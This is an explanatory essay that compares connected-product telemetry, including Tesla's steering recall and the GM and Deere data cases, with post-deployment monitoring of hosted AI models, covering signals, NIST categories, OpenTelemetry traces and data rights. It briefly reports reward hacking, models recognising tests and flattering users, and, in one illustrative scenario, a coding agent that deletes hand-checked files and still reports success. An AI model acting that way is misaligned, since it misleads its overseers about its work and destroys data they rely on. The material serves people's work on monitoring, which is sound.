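# Product clouds and AI monitoring: what connected products teach about collecting field data from deployed models

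## What a product cloud is and how it compares with a hosted AI model

A product cloud is software on a manufacturer's or third party's servers that stores and analyses data from connected products in use and runs some of the products' functions. A lift, jet engine or car with sensors and a network link sends telemetry to those servers. Telemetry is data about its own operation that a system records automatically and sends to whoever maintains it. Engineers look for faults in this data and send back repairs, often as new software.

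*How Smart, Connected Products Are Transforming Competition* (Porter and Heppelmann, 2014) introduced the term "product cloud" to readers of the *Harvard Business Review*. Michael Porter teaches strategy at Harvard Business School, and James Heppelmann was then chief executive of PTC, a Massachusetts software company that sold systems of this kind.

Companies that offer AI models have a similar job. A chatbot or coding agent leaves records of what it did, and somebody has to find and correct its faults. Manufacturers have been doing this with machines for years. How useful their experience is to AI companies depends on how closely a product cloud resembles a hosted AI model.

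### The layers of a connected product

Porter and Heppelmann's scheme has three main layers. At the bottom is the product, where the maker adds sensors, processors and embedded software to the mechanical and electrical parts. Connectivity, the ports, antennas and protocols, joins the product to the servers. The product cloud sits on top and has four parts of its own:

- The product data database collects current and past readings and puts them into a common form.
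- The application platform gives programmers tools for building software on those data quickly.
- The rules and analytics engine holds the logic that turns readings into decisions (close the valve if pressure climbs too high) and searches the data for patterns that nobody has yet written a rule for.
- The applications are the programs on the remote servers that actually monitor and control the product.

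Makers also have to choose which functions run in the machine and which run on a server. A safety shutdown in a nuclear plant must run in the machine because it cannot wait for a network. An interface that changes often is better on the server, where the maker can update it for everyone at once.

A connected product can have four levels of capability, each of which requires the one before it: monitoring, control, optimisation and autonomy. Medtronic's glucose meter uses monitoring to warn patients up to 30 minutes before their blood sugar reaches a threshold. Control means that software, in the product or in the cloud, can change what the product does. Monitoring and control together make optimisation possible. Diebold, for example, watches its cash machines for early signs of trouble and repairs them remotely where it can. Joy Global's mining system has reached autonomy, and cuts coal far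 underground while a control centre on the surface watches for faults.

The article has a commercial purpose as well as a scholarly one. PTC circulated reprints of it, and a sidebar discloses that PTC did business with more than 28,000 companies, many of them named in the text. The examples are mostly successes with few measured results. In one exception, the heater maker A.O. Smith found that few households would pay for fault monitoring on a water heater that rarely breaks, while commercial customers, who often cannot operate without heat, took it up readily. PTC has since left the business. It sold its ThingWorx and Kepware units to the investment firm TPG in March 2026 for $523 million, according to IoT Now's *PTC completes divestiture of Kepware and ThingWorx businesses* (2026). PTC gave a change of focus as its reason, so the sale is weak evidence about product clouds either way. The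 layers are still useful terms for describing product clouds, but evidence that the practice works has to come from particular cases.

### One steering fault, from pothole to repair

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes one such case. On 11 October 2022, Tesla began sending its fleet a new release of firmware, the software embedded in the car. The release recalibrated the power steering to better detect steering assistance that the system should not be giving. On some Model S and Model X cars, the software wrongly classified the jolt from a pothole as such assistance and reduced or cut the power steering. The car sounded a warning, displayed one on the instrument panel, and sent an alert to Tesla.

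By 18 October Tesla had noticed that these alerts were becoming more frequent. The next day it began sending out another release that restored the old values, while its engineers were still working out the cause. They finished a risk assessment on 24 October, and Tesla decided on a formal recall the next day. By 1 November it had counted 314 alerts from US cars that were or might be connected with the fault. The recall covered 40,168 cars, and more than 97% of them already had the repair. Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths.

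That is less than one alert per hundred cars over three weeks. A single garage would probably have seen nothing odd. The pattern was visible only in data from the whole fleet, and only because the steering software already had an alert for this condition.

The fault, like its repair, arrived in a software update. *How Smart, Connected Products Are Transforming Companies*, Porter and Heppelmann's follow-up article, describes cars that stream data to their makers and receive upgrades that prevent problems, so the products keep evolving long after they enter service. Tesla's October release shows that updates can also introduce new defects, so a maker has to keep monitoring its products for as long as it keeps updating them.

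### One request through a hosted model

The AI case involves more companies. A provider develops a model and offers it to others. A deployer builds the model into its own product or work and offers it to users. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app through which people use OpenAI's GPT-4. One company can also fill several roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or of a cloud company, so every request passes through those servers.

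When a user of such an app asks a question, the app sends the text to the provider's servers, usually with instructions of its own. The model generates a response there, and the servers return it to the app. Unless the deployer has arranged otherwise, OpenAI logs the exchange to check for abuse. The log may include the prompt, the response and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety problem requires it. It does not train on the data unless the deployer opts in.

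Approved customers can get zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs after processing. One request can therefore leave a full transcript while an identical one leaves almost nothing, because of a contract the user has never seen. OpenAI now also offers a version of zero data retention with automated safety checks.

The data takes another path when a cloud company hosts the model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Microsoft's filters check prompts and responses as they pass, and if its monitoring system detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by staff. The hosted models themselves store none of this text. Microsoft also promises customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to the companies that made the models, so OpenAI, the company best able to retrain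 its models, cannot read the conversations in which they failed.

| Layer | The steering fault | The request |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Software in the car misreads a jolt, cuts assistance and raises an alert | The user's app sends text; the model is already on the server |
| Connectivity | A wireless link carries the alert | The request carries the record with it |
| Product data database | Alerts from the whole fleet | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs, kept for up to 30 days by default at OpenAI |
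| Rules and analytics engine | A count that shows the alert rate rising | Filters and classifiers that score the text |
| Application platform and applications | A system that sends corrected firmware to each car | Tools for reviewing flagged text, restricting an account or changing the model |

Tesla did not describe its servers in the filing, so the placing of its steps in these layers is an inference.

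### Where the likeness fails

A carmaker has to decide in advance what to measure, and then pay for a sensor and a data link in every car. The provider of a hosted model gets the whole input and output as a by-product of running the model, because the model has to receive text to answer it. In that respect, a hosted model is more like a crash-reporting service for ordinary software, such as Windows Error Reporting, than like a car. Instead of paying to gather the data, the provider pays to store them, read them and get permission to use them.

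Interpreting a hosted model's logs is the hard part. Loss of power steering is by definition a failure, and the car signals it automatically. A wrong answer about a drug dose looks much like a right one, so someone has to judge the text. The log also ends before anyone takes the drug, so someone has to look outside the server to learn the consequences.

A hosted AI model's records also often contain text that a person wrote. Few people mind if an engineer reads a turbine's oil temperature, but users expect their dealings with an AI system to be private and may include personal details, as Stein and colleagues point out. Porter and Heppelmann already considered it unsettled who owns the data from a jet engine, which raises fewer privacy concerns.

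Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and these models send no data back to them. If a deployer runs such a model on rented servers, a host still processes the usage data. If people run it on their own machines, the developer is like a carmaker that sold cars without antennas and kept no list of the buyers. The hosts are then small and scattered, and Stein and colleagues judge that usage data would be difficult to collect at scale.

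The order of capabilities also differs. In Porter and Heppelmann's account, autonomy comes last, once a company can monitor, control and optimise its product. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools, can have considerable autonomy on the day of its release, so its developer has to catch up on monitoring afterwards.

No published work appears to have applied the term "product cloud" to the monitoring of AI. The industry prefers "observability", and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the tools on the market, lists products with that word in their names from Honeycomb, New Relic, Sentry and Splunk. Writers on policy say "post-deployment monitoring". Stein and colleagues come closest to the comparison, but they draw mainly on regulated fields such as drug safety and transport accidents. They note that accident monitoring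 and investigation cut transport deaths sharply only in high-income countries. Comparing a product cloud with a hosted model is therefore an analysis rather than established doctrine. One reason to make the comparison is that people working on AI may be overlooking useful research on monitoring from other fields, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

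### Why testing before release is not enough

Models still need monitoring after release, even though testing beforehand catches many problems. Most tests take place in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently even when it receives the same input twice, and more so when it receives the varied inputs of real use. Some models also detect that they are being tested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that companies have a commercial incentive to release quickly, which makes the problem worse.

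The best attempt to close the gap, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), uses field data. The team took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the team measured after release.

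The team expected GPT-5.4 to show "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which better engineering might remove, but they could discover the error only by measuring again after release. On average, the simulation also did no better than simply assuming that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. That assumption requires measurements of the previous model in use. The simulation can start from public collections of chats instead, which makes its forecasts weaker but still informative.

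Faults that nobody has thought to count are a separate problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a problem of counting species. After *t* test sessions, the probability that the next session contains a new kind of failure is called the missing mass, *R*. The classic Good–Turing estimate of *R* is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by *t*. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, *R* is about 1.2%.

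A developer who keeps checking such a figure and stops when it looks good enough will tend to stop at a point where chance has made it look better than it is. To account for this, Li and colleagues' method has the developer pick a tolerance ε and an error rate α, then gives a stopping point at which *R* is below ε with probability at least 1 − α, however often the developer has checked.

This is a real gain, but ε is never zero. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, a system that handles a million sessions a day could have up to about 100 sessions a day containing a kind of failure that no tester saw. The guarantee also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, but users can change what they ask for.

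Some of those failures will be incidents, meaning events in which a deployed system caused harm or came close to it. Legal definitions are narrower, and Rao and colleagues found that "incident" still lacks a clear meaning in AI, which leaves people unsure what to report and to whom. Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in working use, and sort it into six categories.

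Developers and the organisations that use their models share the work of monitoring. In health care, for example, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift, the gradual change in a system's behaviour, while organisations that adopt a professional tool check whether it is safe in clinical work. Both NIST's guidance on generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models call for monitoring after release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). But many tools lack a plan for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

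## Choosing what to record

A monitoring plan works best when it starts with the decisions people will have to make using the data. Tesla's count of steering alerts was useful because a rise gave engineers grounds to withdraw a firmware release. People who run an AI system face similar decisions, such as whether to go back to the previous model, take a tool away from an agent, rewrite its instructions or refund a customer. Staff need failure rates for two models under similar use to choose between them, but a failure rate won't help them settle a refund, for which they need one conversation in full.

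A company can list in advance the records it will need to work out what went wrong after a failure, even though it can't foresee every failure. It therefore doesn't have to keep everything.

### Whether a signal is worth its cost

Porter and Heppelmann propose that a company ask several questions about each type of data a product might collect. What value does the data create for the product's functions or the company's efficiency? Does it help the company understand how the wider system performs over time? How often must the company collect the data, and how long should it be kept? What risk does it pose to security, privacy or the product itself? The company weighs the value against the costs of sensors, transmission, storage, protection and analysis, and sometimes of buying rights to the data.

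The same signal can be worth recording in one product but not in another. A.O. Smith offers fault monitoring as an option on only a few household water heaters, because few households would pay for it. It is becoming standard on commercial water heaters, because a breakdown costs a business more. Porter and Heppelmann add that the cost of these features tends to fall, so companies should keep repeating the calculation.

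Porter and Heppelmann also warn that makers may add features simply because one more sensor is cheap. A hosted model needs no sensor, so the temptation to record more is stronger, but the test still applies. An hourly count of failed tool calls contains no personal text, and a company can keep it for years at little risk. The full transcript of a conversation with a therapy app is valuable to someone investigating that conversation and to hardly anyone else, and a leak could seriously harm the user. For sensitive data, they suggest storing it in the product itself. The nearest equivalent in AI is for the deployer to keep the transcripts and send the provider only counts.

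### Failures that look like normal operation

Choosing signals is hard mainly because a false answer, unlike an overheated bearing, looks like normal operation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions two such cases. Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. A server would probably have logged both as completed requests. Engineers call these silent failures, and panellists highlighted them in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026).

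An agent may reach the right answer after making unsafe tool calls, or through reasoning that does not support it. Pan and colleagues count both cases as failures, and someone who checks only final answers will miss them.

The direct way to detect failures is to have someone who knows the right answer label each output. But Rao and colleagues found that these labels often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. Most monitoring therefore relies on substitute signals, which are easier to collect but coincide with failure only some of the time.

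### The substitute signals

Ratings, usually a thumbs up or down, only reveal faults that users notice, such as code that won't run or an answer to the wrong question. Someone who asks for a safe drug dose usually doesn't know it, so they are unlikely to notice if the answer is wrong. A participant in one of NIST's workshops also expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Ratings are therefore good for discovering new kinds of complaint, but the share of thumbs down doesn't measure how often the model fails. Training models on ratings is also risky, because a model can learn to please people instead of helping them.

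The log already contains retries and corrections, such as when a user rephrases a question, asks for another answer or writes "no, I meant the other file". These take no extra effort from users, so they include many people who would never fill in a survey. However, some retries are only requests for a second version of a poem, and a person who gives up after one bad answer leaves the same short record as a person who got what they needed.

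Refusals are fairly easy to count, but a count doesn't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. A jump after a release may mean that a new filter is blocking harmless requests. But Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and declines, or hands the matter to a person. A count also misses the requests that the model should have refused and didn't, so a falling count may mean that the model has improved or got worse.

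Of these signals, tool errors are the most like a machine fault. When a call times out or a program rejects its input, the software records the error automatically. Pan and colleagues list a spike in tool errors, together with tasks that take more steps than usual, as a sign that a tool or its surroundings have changed. Calls that succeed but should not have been made produce no error. To find them, Pan and colleagues recommend watching for attempts at destructive actions, requests for credentials and targets outside the scope of the task. Suspicious-looking commands are a poor guide on their own, so the monitor has to compare what the agent is doing with what it was authorised to do.

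Human overrides occur when a person rejects a proposed action, stops an agent or rewrites its draft. Each one is a judgement by somebody who probably knows the work, so it is more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Overrides exist only where people review what the system does. Their rate can fall because the model has improved or because reviewers have started to approve everything without reading it. A company can tell which by timing reviews, or by planting a few known errors and seeing who finds them.

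Classifier scores cover outputs that nobody complained about. A classifier can score every response for signs of self-harm or leaked personal data, for example, and a second language model can grade quality in a similar way. The scores cover only the categories that their designers chose, and some are wrong. The text may also contain too little information to score reliably. Rao and colleagues cite this limitation in Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, which cannot establish for certain what a user intended by a request.

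Later outcomes, such as a refund, a hospital readmission or a code change that developers had to undo, are closest to the harm. They are also the slowest signal and the hardest to trace to one response, and they usually sit in another organisation's records. In Porter and Heppelmann's example, the thermostat maker Nest wanted to reduce energy use, so it obtained peak demand data from the electricity grid because no thermostat could measure that demand. A company that sells an AI tutor needs exam results for the same reason, and it has to keep an identifier that links them to the lessons.

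Signals that fail for different reasons are worth combining. If thumbs up and undone code changes both rise after a release, the new model is probably more agreeable and less competent. Workshop participants warned NIST about two problems in choosing measures. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it, and the streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. Tool errors and classifier scores are the easiest signals on this list to collect, so a team will probably rely on them too much.

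### NIST's six categories as a checklist

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far to find out what people who monitor AI want to measure. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers. It drafted categories from an initial set of 23 papers and revised them after participants commented. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into the resulting six categories.

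| Category | Question | A possible record for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of its code changes that pass the project's tests, by model version |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, outages and failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How much developers rewrite its code, and how long they take over an approval |
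| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Requests for credentials, and actions that follow instructions hidden in a web page |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Which permissions applied, and who granted them |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Surveys of developers' skills and working conditions, since logs contain little on this |

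The table's categories and questions come from NIST, and the coding-agent column is an illustration. A team can use the table as a checklist by naming at least one record for each row or writing down why it has none. Teams of engineers may well fill in only the first two rows.

NIST found no agreement on what belongs in the last column. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", one participant said, and participants also lacked trusted standards, vetted tools and baselines for measuring decline. They mostly knew what to monitor for functionality and wanted better methods, but they were unsure what to look for in compliance. One participant's organisation could not build a common monitoring platform for its own products because useful measures depend so heavily on the application.

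This is a survey of opinion, and it did not test whether any method works. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose several roles. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before much of the current use of agents. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which concentrated more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors. That fits the substitute signals, where people's reactions are plentiful but hard to interpret. Participants also thought companies should think harder about what their existing telemetry reveals about how people use these systems.

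### What a trace of an agent must contain

Counts and scores can show that something is wrong, but finding the cause requires a trace, the ordered record of one AI task with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and timings. For an agent, the trace must also record the circumstances in which it acted. Pan and colleagues want the log to link each task to the system's configuration and amount of use, what the agent retrieved and remembered, the permissions the system checked, and any human intervention, outside effect and recovery. A company may protect sensitive content, but the log must keep enough detail for someone to reconstruct the event.

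Configuration matters because any part of it can cause the failure. A deployer may change the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) several times while the model stays the same. A tool's maker may change what its commands do. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires whenever the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. If a failure rate is recorded without version numbers, people will therefore soon be unable to tell which system it describes.

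The trace should record the permissions an agent had when it acted, because someone may tighten them before an administrator looks them up a week later. When one agent delegates to another, the trace should also include the original authorisation, because a summary passed between agents can omit the limits on what was authorised.

Investigators cannot rely on rerunning a task to recover a missing output, because the model may not repeat it. Pan and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out before it acts can be a rationalisation, so it may suggest a cause without proving one. They also report that even with good traces, it is still difficult to diagnose what kind of fault occurred and where. One reason is that parts of a single task often run on different machines or at different companies, and workshop participants told NIST that logging across them is hard.

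### The state of the logging standard

A common format would make those separate logs easier to join. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared names and formats for telemetry, has been developing one for generative AI. Its conventions describe a task as a series of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

The conventions are useful but unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added tool definitions, details of tool calls and a record for evaluation results, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that they were still labelled "Development" there and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. In November, OpenTelemetry's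 *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reported that fitting each new agent framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

Because the standard is unfinished, its field names can change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name finds nothing in records that use the new one. Existing software is supposed to keep producing the old version unless its user chooses otherwise, so two systems can both follow the conventions and use different field names. A company that adopts the conventions should store the version number with every trace.

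The conventions' requirements have a more serious gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as published before the June move, makes the text of messages, system instructions and tool definitions optional. It warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool definitions can be large, which are both good reasons. But its tables have no field for permissions or for the version of the system prompt, so a deployer could follow every requirement and still be unable to explain why an agent did something. A partial fix is to raise the agent's version number, which does have a field, each time the prompt changes.

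### A record for a coding agent that deletes the wrong files

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear out some old test output. The agent runs a command that deletes everything in the `data` folder whose name begins with "test". Along with the old output, this deletes `test_labels`, a folder of answers that colleagues had checked by hand. The command succeeds, the agent reports that the job is done, and the developer sees a tidy folder and clicks thumbs-up. Two days later, a colleague notices that the answers are gone.

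Ratings, retries, refusals and tool errors did not reveal this failure. The only signal was the colleague's later complaint, and the investigation depends on what the company recorded when the failure happened. The names in code type below are from OpenTelemetry.

| Field | Value in this case | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier (`gen_ai.conversation.id`) | One number for the whole session | Connects a complaint made two days later with the right task |
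| Order and time of steps | The agent deleted without first listing the folder | Shows whether it checked before it acted |
| Agent version (`gen_ai.agent.version`) | Released that morning | Points to changes in the deployer's own software |
| Model requested and model that answered (`gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`) | A general name, and a dated version of that model | The same general name can lead to different versions at different times |
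| System prompt version | 52, which lacks a line in version 51 telling the agent to ask before deleting | Separates a change of instructions from a change of model |
| User's request (`gen_ai.input.messages`) | "Clear out the old test output" | Establishes what the developer authorised |
| Tool definitions (`gen_ai.tool.definitions`) | A general command line, with no separate tool for deletion | Shows what choices the agent had and how the deployer described them |
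| Permissions in force | Write access to the whole project | Separates a breach of limits from limits that were too wide |
| Tool call and its arguments (in `gen_ai.output.messages`) | Delete `data/test*` | Preserves the action itself, which the agent's summary may misdescribe |
| Files affected | 212, of which nine were in `test_labels` | The pattern alone does not reveal what it matched that day |
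| Error (`error.type`) | Absent, because the command worked | Confirms that an alarm on tool errors would have stayed silent |
| Human approval | The agent did not ask for any | Separates the agent's mistake from a reviewer's |
| Recovery and severity | Seven files restored from backup, two lost | Helps staff rank the incident and check that backups work |
| Exposure | 18,000 delete commands across all users that week | Turns one incident into a rate |

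The tool that carries out the deletion should write the list of affected files, because the agent had already reported success. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend that every action with outside effects pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. That checkpoint is also a good place to keep the log.

With these fields, an investigator can see two possible causes, the line missing from the prompt and the wide permissions. The investigator can then run the same request several times in a copy of the project, under prompt versions 51 and 52, to see how much the line mattered. If it mattered a great deal, the deployer can restore it the same day. If the agent deletes without asking under both versions, it would be better to narrow the permissions or require approval for any deletion that uses a pattern. Without the prompt version, the team would know little about the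 configuration beyond the model's name, and might well blame the model.

The answers to Porter and Heppelmann's questions about retention and risk also differ by field. Version numbers, permissions and the error field take up little space and seldom identify anyone, so a deployer can keep them for every task and for a long time. The request, the command and the file names are more sensitive, since a file name can contain a client's name or the title of an unannounced product.

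## Settling who controls the data

A trace like the coding agent's helps only if the people investigating the failure are allowed to read it. In that example, a developer typed the request, the deployer wrote the system prompt, and the provider's model generated the command, so the developer, deployer and provider each have some claim to the trace.

Porter and Heppelmann asked the same question about a connected aircraft engine. The rightful owner of its data could be the engine's supplier, the company that built the airframe, or the airline that owns and flies the plane. The word "owner" runs together four questions:

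- Who holds the data?
- Who may see them?
- For what purposes may those people use them?
- Who can demand a copy, or demand deletion?

The companies can answer all four questions without agreeing on who owns the data. The engine supplier might hold the readings, show the airline the readings from its own planes, and use them to plan maintenance but not to advise a rival airline. The airline might be entitled to a full copy if it moves its maintenance elsewhere. Porter and Heppelmann describe a similar compromise for component suppliers, who learn how their part is performing but not where it is. They add that a supplier who knows too little about how people use the product may be slower to improve it.

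In 2014, users of many products gave broad consent with one click at first use, which let the maker collect and use data with few constraints. Porter and Heppelmann expected stricter contracts to replace these agreements and advised companies to act before the change came. Stricter terms followed, but in the best-documented cases regulators imposed them. General Motors was still enrolling drivers with a single click in April 2024.

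### General Motors and the second purpose

General Motors (GM) sells cars with OnStar, a connected service that began in 1996 as a way to reach emergency help. In its *Complaint* of January 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, describes two programs that collected data from these cars.

One GM program sent a car's precise location to the company every three seconds once the driver switched on the ignition. GM created the program for internal purposes and ran it on a limited number of cars, but by 2018 its privacy assessments listed "data monetization" as the main purpose. The program grew from about 500,000 cars to about nine million because a contract with an outside company required it. Companies that licensed the data used it for purposes such as analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

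The other program, Smart Driver, recorded hard braking, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat-belt use. GM presented it as a way for drivers to assess their own driving. GM also sold the records to Verisk and LexisNexis, which compile reports on consumers. Some insurers used those reports to raise premiums or refuse cover.

Many of these drivers had clicked "accept". A screen at the dealership offered Smart Driver together with alerts about tyre pressure, oil changes and theft, with one button to accept them all. The summary that followed listed only "Notifications". Anyone who tried to decline the OnStar terms on the previous screen saw a warning that declining would turn off automatic crash response. GM thus used safety features to obtain consent for an unrelated data business.

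GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires GM to obtain separate consent for each unrelated feature that uses driving or location data. GM may not make the product worse for people who refuse, unless the feature technically needs the data. It must also publish how long it keeps each type of data and why, and let drivers get a copy of their data or have it deleted. According to the FTC, these duties last 20 years, and for the first five GM may not disclose the data to consumer reporting agencies at all. The order covers cars that individuals use, but not those that businesses and rental fleets buy.

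The order's exceptions are its most useful part for anyone planning AI monitoring. GM needs no consent to investigate safety problems, carry out recalls, diagnose faulty parts, or improve and develop products. Marketing does not count as improvement, and GM may share data with outsiders for improvement only after removing anything that links it to a person or car. The FTC therefore let GM use the same source of data for safety work and product improvement. The order binds only GM, but it is a detailed example of purpose limits a regulator accepted.

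The order is weaker on data GM has already shared. GM must ask the companies that received the data to delete it, but may resume sharing once a company confirms that it has received the request, without waiting for proof of deletion.

State cases against GM followed. In May, the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) announced a $12.75 million settlement, the state's first under its data-minimisation rule, which limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. California alleged that GM had kept data long after it needed them for OnStar, and then sold them. In October, GM agreed to pay 36 states $220 million, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states' allegations concern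 nearly 10.3 million drivers.

GM reportedly earned about $20 million from Verisk and LexisNexis, so these two settlements cost it more than 11 times as much. The $20 million excludes whatever GM earned from the location program. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a similar suit by Texas is still open, and that the states claim GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers it was not monitoring them. GM then quietly removed them from Smart Driver but did not withdraw their data from the brokers and insurers.

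### John Deere and the tools to read the data

Many farmers could not find out what was wrong with their Deere & Company tractors, even though they owned the machines outright. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which five states joined, alleged that Deere offered its full repair software only to authorised dealers. It reads and clears fault codes and installs the software that replacement electronic parts need. It also gives access to a database of known problems and their solutions, and to a helpdesk where Deere's engineers work on new problems.

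Farmers could buy a weaker version for $3,160 for the first year. It gave them less diagnostic information, could not reprogram parts and did not include the database. A Deere employee wrote that the price would put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". Of the 2,958 fault codes across 14 families of equipment that needed a dealer to resolve, only 185 came with a message telling the owner to contact one. A farmer who switched to another make also risked losing the data that the Deere machines had generated.

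In July 2026 Deere agreed to a settlement without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent repairers the same repair resources as dealers, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. These include fault codes, live and stored readings, and the database of solutions. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide some of them, including its automated reports on a machine's health. It may require repairers to get the owner's consent, but may not make that consent unreasonably hard to obtain. Once more than half of its US dealer locations have a new repair tool, Deere must make it available to owners and independent repairers too.

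The FTC notes that the order takes full legal force when the judge signs it, but Deere promised to comply in the meantime. Deere also agreed to pay $99 million to settle a class action on behalf of more than 200,000 farmers, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). In September, Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) still described that deal as proposed.

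A right to a copy of the data is therefore of little use without the means to interpret it. An AI deployer may hold every transcript from its own app and still not know that the provider has changed the model, or that other customers have reported the same fault. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every category of monitoring.

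### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025, writes some of these rights into general law. Anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product can obtain the data that its use generates, free of charge and in a machine-readable format. Users can also have the data sent to a third party, such as an independent repairer. A manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data from the product for its own purposes. For products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, manufacturers must build in access to the data.

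These rights cover raw readings and the information needed to interpret them, but not conclusions the manufacturer draws from the data through further analysis. Neither the user nor the third party may use the data to build a competing product.

Manufacturers generally have to share data even when it contains trade secrets. A manufacturer has to identify the secret and agree with the user on ways to protect it, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the data if they cannot agree or the user breaks the agreement. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, where it can show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage despite the protections, and it must notify the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed also allowing refusal when there is a high risk that the secret would leak to countries with weaker protection. A company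 that relies on the trade-secret rules should check the proposal's current status.

An ordinary website chatbot falls outside these rights, because a connected product has to be a physical item. The Act does cover virtual assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product, such as a car or household appliance. It may therefore cover the record of a command to turn on a car's heating, but not a conversation about history on the same screen. Separate rules in the Act help business customers switch cloud services and take their data with them, and these may apply to a hosted AI service. For most chatbot users in Europe, however, the General Data Protection Regulation is more useful, as it lets people request a copy or deletion of their personal data.

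### What AI providers may keep and use

The terms for consumers differ from those for businesses, and providers revise them often. Under the terms that the three main providers had in late 2025, their consumer chatbots worked as follows:

| Provider | Training on conversations | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Allowed unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days |
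| Anthropic (Claude) | Depends on a choice that each user makes in the settings | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise about 30 days after deletion |
| Google (Gemini) | Allowed while the user's activity setting is on | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Exceptions to these choices matter for monitoring. Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems flagged a breach of the usage rules, and could use flagged conversations to improve its abuse detection even if the user had refused training. At OpenAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could release the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. Few people who click are likely to realise that rating a response can also give the company permission to train on the conversation.

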